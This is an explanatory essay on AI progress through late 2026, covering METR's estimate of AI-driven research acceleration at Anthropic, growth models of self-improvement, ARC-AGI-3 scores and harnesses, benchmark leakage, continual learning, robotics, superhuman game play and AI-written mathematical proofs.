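AI already contributes to AI research. The best outside evidence of how much is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving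 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

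METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then on the simplest reading it would have risen by only 20% without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gain on messier work may be different.

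Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR worked out from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

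Other figures from the companies are more dramatic, mostly because they measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic has also reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that coding agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time and doesn't count discoveries or successful experiments.

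The amount of code written can easily rise eightfold while the pace of progress only doubles. If writing code once took up 57% of the work of improving a model, and everything else takes as long as before, writing code eight times as fast would double the overall pace. Writing it instantly would raise the pace to only 2.3 times the original. For progress to go much faster than that, AI would have to take over the rest of the work too.

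Automated research has begun to supply AI advances. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent activity. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a later OpenAI report in which agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

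### When improvements speed up further improvement

A doubled pace is very different from a pace that keeps doubling. Ord examines the difference, starting from an equation that economists often use:

$$\dot{A} = kA^r$$

- $A$ is some measure of how capable or efficient AI is.
- $\dot{A}$ is how fast $A$ is rising.
- $k$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- $r$ determines how much faster improvement becomes as $A$ rises.

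Suppose that the first doubling of $A$ takes twelve months. The equation then gives these times, in months:

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

When $r$ is 1, growth is exponential. When $r$ is 1.5, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. Nobody expects infinite capability, but the equation could still describe much of the rise before something stops it.

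To see what $r$ might be, economists break research down further:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is how productive it is.
- $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce 62% more.
- $\beta$ represents how much harder new ideas become to find as $A$ rises.

If AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to the efficiency of AI, because doubling the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, so growth keeps accelerating when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

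Ord's main objection is that this treats improvement as continuous. AI improves in rounds, and each round takes time to design, train and test a system, which Ord calls the generation time. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 thought experiment, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until infinitely many doublings have happened after four years. If no round could take less than six months, the first four years would contain only four doublings. Ord proves that, however large the gain from each round, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

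A round in which an AI rewrites its own harness can already take only seconds, but these improvements would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. A better method of initial training takes months to develop, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord expects growth to speed up as AI shortens the rounds, then settle at a faster but steady rate until AI approaches some ceiling. Steady growth could still be extremely fast. If each round improved AI by 50%, going from one round a year to one a month would raise the yearly gain from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold.

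Measurements of the present pace can't show which kind of growth is under way. Whether growth runs away depends on how $\dot{A}$ responds to $A$ at every level, but we can measure only the small range AI has already covered, and returns could strengthen or weaken beyond it. Even steadily rising growth rates don't show that growth will run away. In Ord's example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity if the pattern continues. METR's estimates are also much too rough to identify the kind of growth, since they are compatible with anything from a slight speedup to nearly a tripling.

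In the economists' version, the runaway growth is in efficiency, and Ord warns that even unlimited efficiency might not produce general intelligence. Much recent progress depends on answers that a program can check, and AI might level off on tasks where no program can check the answers.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence against runaway growth is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the amount of research with the progress it produced. The number of components on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster.

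Ideas can get harder to find without preventing runaway growth, because what matters is how quickly they get harder. While a technology improves at a steady rate, extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so

$$\lambda \times (\text{growth rate of research effort}) = \beta \times (\text{growth rate of the technology}).$$

So $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ whenever the technology has improved faster than research effort has grown. This is true of chips, which improved by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. It is not true of the economy as a whole, where research effort grew by about 4% a year and productivity by less than half that.

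For AI, the result depends on what counts as research effort. If effort means the number of researchers, AI passes, because a threefold gain in efficiency every year comes to about 59,000-fold in a decade, and the number of researchers can't have grown nearly that much. If progress depends mainly on computing power for experiments, AI probably fails. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, faster than efficiency has improved, and the power available for experiments may have grown at a similar rate. This result supports Gundlach and colleagues' suspicion that growing budgets explain most of the measured gains from algorithms.

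The test assumes that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stay the same, which Ord's argument gives reason to doubt, but it still identifies what people who disagree about automated research most need to know. Millions of AI researchers could replace scarce human labour, but they would still have to share the available computers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell from the report how much the company's progress depends on experiments.

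## Which human abilities current systems still lack

Critics most often say that AI lacks the ability to learn an unfamiliar task, retain what it has learned, learn from little experience, work for a long time without supervision, use a body, or do an ordinary job. In 2026 the evidence changed most for unfamiliar tasks, because AI went from almost zero to a perfect score on a set of games within eight months.

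### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how efficiently an AI learns something new. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games made by the foundation's own studio. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner.

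The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game's first level is easy and teaches the basic rule, and later levels combine that rule with others. The designers ran programs that pressed keys at random to make sure that players couldn't pass the later levels by luck.

To compare AI with people, the foundation paid 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games, with no training and one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can. Across the 25 public games in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14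 finished one of the hardest. The hidden games, which count for the official scores, are harder than the public ones.

An AI's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

- $h$ is the number of actions that the median player needed, among those who finished the level.
- $a$ is the number that the AI needed.
- $S$ is the AI's score for the level.

If the median player took 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. An AI that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. Without the squaring it would score 10%, which the foundation considers too generous to a system that tries things blindly. In official runs, an AI would never reach 100 actions, because the foundation would stop it at 50, five times the human number.

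An AI that finishes a level in fewer actions than the human baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for a weaker result on another level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. Only actions that affect the game are counted, so thinking does not lower the score.

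### From under 1% to 100%

The best of the four leading models that the foundation tested in March scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why such models failed. They usually identified what a key did but didn't turn the observation into a rule they could plan with. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. They sometimes won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

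The scores then rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the November scores of 100% and 97.7%, and Faisal gives the standard scores for October and November. ARC Prize doesn't say which harness produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it can't be the standard one.

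Astra's notes from its games show little of the earlier confusion. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. On average, it needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median human player. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI learned to finish the games.

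### What the two harnesses show

The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The provider's harness keeps the reasoning too, and it condenses long sessions instead of cutting off the beginning.

OpenAI had found out in July how much this matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. Turning on those two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote only a sixth as much text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

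The software explains only part of Astra's result, although the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the result to it. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ones, so most of the improvement must come from the model. The settings give no hints about the games. They only let the model keep its own thoughts, as people do, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would probably play badly too.

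Other harnesses give the model much more help. Researchers at Duke University designed one using three of the public games and tried it on the rest. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. In that case people supplied the general method, and finding such a method is part of what the test was supposed to measure.

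The standard harness still reveals a real weakness. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with only its notes, and the best model loses a sixth of its score that way. Such a model can work out a game but doesn't always identify what it will need to remember. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains low scores differently, as a problem of perception rather than planning, since the AI receives each picture as a grid of numbers. ARC Prize disagrees in its technical report, because the right strategy sometimes let a model solve a game with its input unchanged.

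### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI, and repeated this when Astra almost achieved one. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a fixed, pass-or-fail goal. Few real problems are this predictable or clearly defined. A new manager, for instance, has to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and colleagues react differently from one day to the next.

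The test also does not measure cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human players cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore played "as efficiently as a human" only in the number of moves. The cost gap is weak evidence about future systems, because the price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly.

No successor test was available in early December 2026. Faisal reports that the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

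### Exam questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, science and the humanities, written by nearly a thousand experts. Its makers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which guaranteed low initial scores. When they published it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 57.2% for Astra with tools such as web search, and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

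No person could come close to these scores, because each question needs specialist knowledge and nobody is a specialist in everything, so the exam is poor evidence about which human abilities AI lacks. Its answer key also contains errors. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

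### Whether the answers had leaked

Models train on much of the internet, including many test questions and their answers, so a high score may come partly from memory. Landgrebe and Smith use this to dismiss test scores as evidence against their impossibility argument.

Their best example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as automatic checks that rejected correct programs. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

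Faulty checks lower scores, and leaked solutions raise them. The 59.4% figure represents 82 of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, about a sixth of the whole set, although it looked only at those where flaws were most likely. Landgrebe and Smith add that leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, whose makers tried to prevent leaks. They concede that the Pro problems were also longer and harder. Models have since improved on SWE-bench Pro, and by December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 55.6% for GPT-5.2.

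A model can gain an unfair advantage on a test without seeing the exact questions. Each colour in Chollet's older ARC puzzles has a number, and Google's Gemini 3 called 3 green and 6 magenta although nobody had told it what the numbers meant. The foundation concluded that the model's training included a lot of ARC material. A company could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train its model on them, so hardly anything in the real test would be new to it.

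The best check is a test on material that didn't exist when the model trained, or that nobody outside has seen. OpenAI did this for computer security, where models have to turn known software flaws into working attacks:

| | Older flaws | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Both models did far worse on recent flaws than on older ones. This may be partly because the newer software is harder to attack, but the drop is also consistent with the older scores coming partly from memorization. However, the improvement from one model to the next was larger on the recent flaws. Memorization may therefore inflate a model's scores without explaining why the next model does better.

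The official ARC-AGI-3 scores come from 55 private games, which the foundation deliberately made different from the public ones. There is a small risk of leaks, because the models run on the companies' own computers during the test. OpenAI says the two harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't rule out similar games in the training data. Another 55 games are for a competition in which programs run without internet access, so nobody can copy the games. The winner scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. Because competitors can tailor their programs to the test, this shows that a program on modest hardware can learn hidden games, but not that a general-purpose model can. AI's new mathematical proofs are also hard to attribute to leaks, since there was no answer to leak.

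### Keeping what was learned

Astra can master a game, but the experience doesn't change its network. It starts the next game with the same abilities as before, unless someone gives it the notes from the last one. People build up skill from experience over months, which is why continual learning is on nearly every list of abilities that AI systems still lack.

Most of the practical work in 2026 went into better notes. OpenAI's programming tool now lets Astra keep notes through long jobs and search everything it did earlier, because repeated summaries tend to lose details such as why a repair failed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns the games only through its context and its own files. It tries a few actions at a time and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public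 leaderboard with an openly available model on a single graphics processor, so good note-keeping doesn't need the largest models.

Changing the network itself is harder, because training on new material usually damages older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model rewrite short articles as study notes and then train on the notes. It then correctly answered 47% of questions about the articles without looking at them, compared with 33.5% after training on the articles themselves. But as it learned from new articles, it got worse at questions about earlier ones.

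*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, January 2026) makes some progress on teaching a model new skills without weakening its old ones. The researchers first show the model an example of a new skill, which lets it perform the skill while the example is in view. They then train the same model to respond that way without the example. Because the model learns from its own responses, the training disturbs the rest of the network less than training on someone else's would. In their tests, one model learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones.

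That is encouraging, but a person learns thousands of things in a year at work, mostly without anyone preparing examples, and nobody has shown that the method works at that scale. The method may not need to if Brockman is right that notes can do the same job. Work that lasts for months would test whether he is.

### How much experience a child needs

Language models need far more data than children do. These are rough figures:

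| | Child | AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | At most about 100 million by age 13 | About 11 trillion (Llama 3, 2024) |
| Hours of seeing | About 16,000 by age 4 | More than 1 million (V-JEPA 2, 2025) |

The language model gets about 110,000 times as many words as the child, and the video model about 60 times as many hours.

Comparing word counts may exaggerate how much more data machines need, because a child also sees, hears and touches things. LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second. Over 16,000 hours that comes to about 115 terabytes, roughly twice the size of the text that Llama 3 trained on. But blind children learn to speak well without this visual data, so it can't explain most of the difference. Inherited brain wiring may explain more of it, if evolution has built in some of what a machine has to learn from data.

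Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of six months and two years. When they gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a simple network can learn the meanings of some words from a small part of one child's experience, though two-year-olds can do much more than match words to pictures.

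In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde tested how far today's methods can go with little data. He trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand of Chollet's first ARC puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the test puzzles, while the best large models now score 98.5%. The large models were trained on far more data, probably including many similar puzzles.

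How AI learning compares with human learning depends greatly on whether the human is a newborn or an adult. A network that starts from nothing needs vastly more data than a baby to become competent at language. But adults learning a new game draw on what they already know, and so does Astra, which needed half as many moves as they did. The data requirement is mainly a problem in fields with few records to train on. It also suggests that brains learn in a better way, as Byrnes believes, but it doesn't prevent a company with enough data from reaching human level without a better method.

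### Long work without supervision

METR, which assessed Anthropic's research speed, is best known for measuring how long a task AI can complete. It has human experts do software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^b}$$

- $t$ is the time that a human expert needs for the task.
- $p$ is the probability that the model completes it.
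- $H$ is the model's time horizon. When $t$ equals $H$, the probability is 50%.
- $b$ determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and $b$ is 1, it completes half of 12-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. For an employer who needs 80% reliability, its horizon is therefore three hours. These times are how long the tasks take humans, and the model may finish much sooner.

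From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, it had already risen from about five hours to about 12, as Cotra (2026) acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would take. By November, the abilities most useful for AI research had become even harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

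The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in horizons may have come from passing through this easier range.

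A more basic limitation is that METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of software work with clear criteria for success. They don't involve colleagues who change their minds or goals that nobody has written down. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from test scores with data on actual work at two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. Naam's estimates extrapolate METR's results to newer models, so the comparison is mainly evidence against the extrapolation. But the gap is consistent with OpenAI's report that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours on that kind of work.

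AI agents can work for days, but the results are often poor. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, mentions an experiment in which agents did scientific research on their own for six days with a budget of $3,000. They read the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak ideas and had trouble using reviewers' comments, and the reviewers recommended rejecting the papers.

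### Ordinary jobs

A job combines most of these abilities. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that the research organisation Epoch AI needed done. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models in the title, which rank highest in Epoch AI's own index of test scores.

This result comes from one small organisation with specialist staff. Most adults wouldn't meet its standard without training either, so the result doesn't prove that the models fall short of a typical adult. It does show that test scores overstate how well a model can replace a good employee. An employer would also expect a new employee who fell short in the first week to improve, which again depends on continual learning.

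AI systems have improved quickly at simulated office work. On AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and Astra, two months newer, scored 41.4%. The improvement was smaller on OSWorld 2.0, where the model operates ordinary computer programs, from 65.7% to 72.6%. An employer would still have to find and fix the failures, which can take longer than doing the task.

### Physical skill

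AGI Society lists Steve Wozniak's coffee test among the proposed tests of general intelligence. In this test, a robot must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. The unfamiliar home is the hard part. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had made espresso for 13 hours on a professional machine, after practising and learning from its mistakes. Practice more than doubled its robots' speed on some of the hardest tasks.

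Robots do much worse across a wide range of chores. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household activities, such as tidying a room or preparing food. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, about 1,200 hours in total, of people steering the robots through the same activities. The winning system still scored only 26%, including partial credit for unfinished activities. Most people could do such chores in an unfamiliar house without a demonstration.

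Driving is the main exception. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) found that in 56.7 million miles of driving, the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. But the cars drive only in areas that Waymo has prepared for them, so LeCun's claim that no car drives itself everywhere still holds.

How much the gap in physical skill matters depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of theirs, while Hassabis includes them. By his standard, robotics may well delay human-level AI the longest, because collecting experience with physical objects costs companies more than collecting text.

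## Whether systems trained on human work can go past it

Language models learned most of what they can do from text that people wrote, which suggests a limit on their skill. A model's training error is lowest when it gives a high probability to whatever the writer wrote next, including mistakes. In the middle of a beginner's chess game, the best prediction is a beginner's move. More data and computing power make the imitation more exact, so by this argument a model's skill should level off at the skill of the people it learned from. Sutton's complaint that language models learn only what a person would say supports the same conclusion.

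Predicting human writing perfectly would take far more than human skill. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone writing down the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes has to work backwards from the product, which nobody can do if each prime has 300 digits. Real models are nowhere near perfect prediction, but AI has passed human skill in other ways. Developers can reward a system for results that a program can check, or let it search through many possibilities before it answers. A system can also combine what many people know when no one person knows it all.

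### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first network to imitate human players. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. The rewarded version beat the imitating one in more than 80% of games. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a famous move that it estimated a human would have chosen about once in 10,000 times.

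AlphaGo improved on its network's first guess by searching through many continuations before each move. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used this kind of search to learn without human games. The network suggested moves, the search found better ones, and the network trained on those, so the next search started from a better network. On DeepMind's rating scale, the finished network scored 3055 when it played its first guess and 5185 with search.

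DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better than the self-taught network at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. AlphaZero then used self-play to learn chess and shogi as well as Go.

Combining people's knowledge can help a system surpass them even without search or rewards. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network only on chess games by players rated up to 1000. When it always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a level of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than the one a particular player would make. The method did not work with games by players rated up to 1500, perhaps because their choices varied less.

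Superhuman programs can still have weaknesses. KataGo plays Go far better than any professional, but researchers trained another program to look for flaws in its play and found that KataGo misjudged certain encircled groups of stones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, used this flaw to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

### How far past humans chess programs have gone

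Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by only 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. Ratings show how much room there was above him. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

- $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of players $A$ and $B$.
- $E_A$ is the score that $A$ can expect per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, has a rating of about 2840, and the program Stockfish has about 3650 on computer rating lists. With a gap of 810 points, Carlsen would be expected to score about one point in a hundred games, for example from two draws and 98 losses. This estimate is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

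Draws make the gap between very strong players look smaller than it is. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839 against the Stockfish of the time. Its score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo points. Counting only decisive games, it won about 26 for every one it lost, which would correspond to a lead of 565 points.

Nearly all experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Suppose a program is already so accurate that no opponent, however intelligent, could beat it in more than 2% of games. An opponent who won 2% and drew the rest would score 51%, a lead of only 7 rating points. Chess therefore has a ceiling, and the best programs may be close to it. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can reach the ceiling. If chess ratings levelled off, that would be little evidence that intelligence itself levels off.

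Handicap games show some of the difference in skill that draws hide. A version of the chess program Leela Chess Zero beats many grandmasters in fast games even when it starts without one of its knights.

AI took decades to cross the human range in most games:

| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best humans | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draughts | 1950s | 1994 | About 40 years |
| Chess | 1950s | 1997 | About 40 years |
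| Go | 1968 | 2016 | 48 years |
| StarCraft | About 2000 | 2019 (high professional level) | About 20 years |

Most of that time went into finding a good method and waiting for faster computers. Once DeepMind had the method, AlphaGo Zero crossed the whole range in a single training run of under three days. Mathematics falls in between. In 2022 a leading language model still failed many school arithmetic problems. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 14 months later AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

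### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a better test than a game because it has no final score. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". De Toffoli and Duede quote him in *After Math* (2026) and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Gödel's theorem rules that out in the literal sense.

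Mathematics also has an excellent way to check proofs. In the programming language Lean, each step is code that a small program can verify. An AI system can try a step, learn whether it is valid and try again, without waiting for a person.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with speeds that become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's proof of September 8 shows that it can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to the company's account, summarised by Shepherd (2026) in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, groups of agents explored different versions of the problem, and a result on the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, was fed back into the search. The search took 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The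 Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at $15 million or more.

People supplied the strategy, which all sides trace to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Aaronson. Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist, describes it as repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a flow, with the existing flow amplifying each set of ripples until that set takes over, just in time for the next. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already pursuing this approach with AI. Buckmaster has questioned whether their private sessions with an OpenAI tool informed the company's work. OpenAI denies that they did.

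Lean confirms the theorem but not necessarily the 166-page written argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on more than 370 problems. That was roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems it had given the model, mostly with a single prompt. People chose the problems and wrote the earlier literature but gave the model hardly any guidance. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

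In August, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote in *The End of Mathematics* (2026) that some of AI's independent results had a "last mile" flavour, because they completed a problem after deep recent work by others. Some of the autumn's results went further. Experts have worked through one OpenAI proof, of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and a mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

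**VP ≠ VNP** concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a 100-by-100 table, both formulas have about $10^{158}$ terms, but a textbook shortcut gives the determinant in several hundred thousand steps. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that he was right, each with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. People had supplied the question and decades of partial results. Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the field, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

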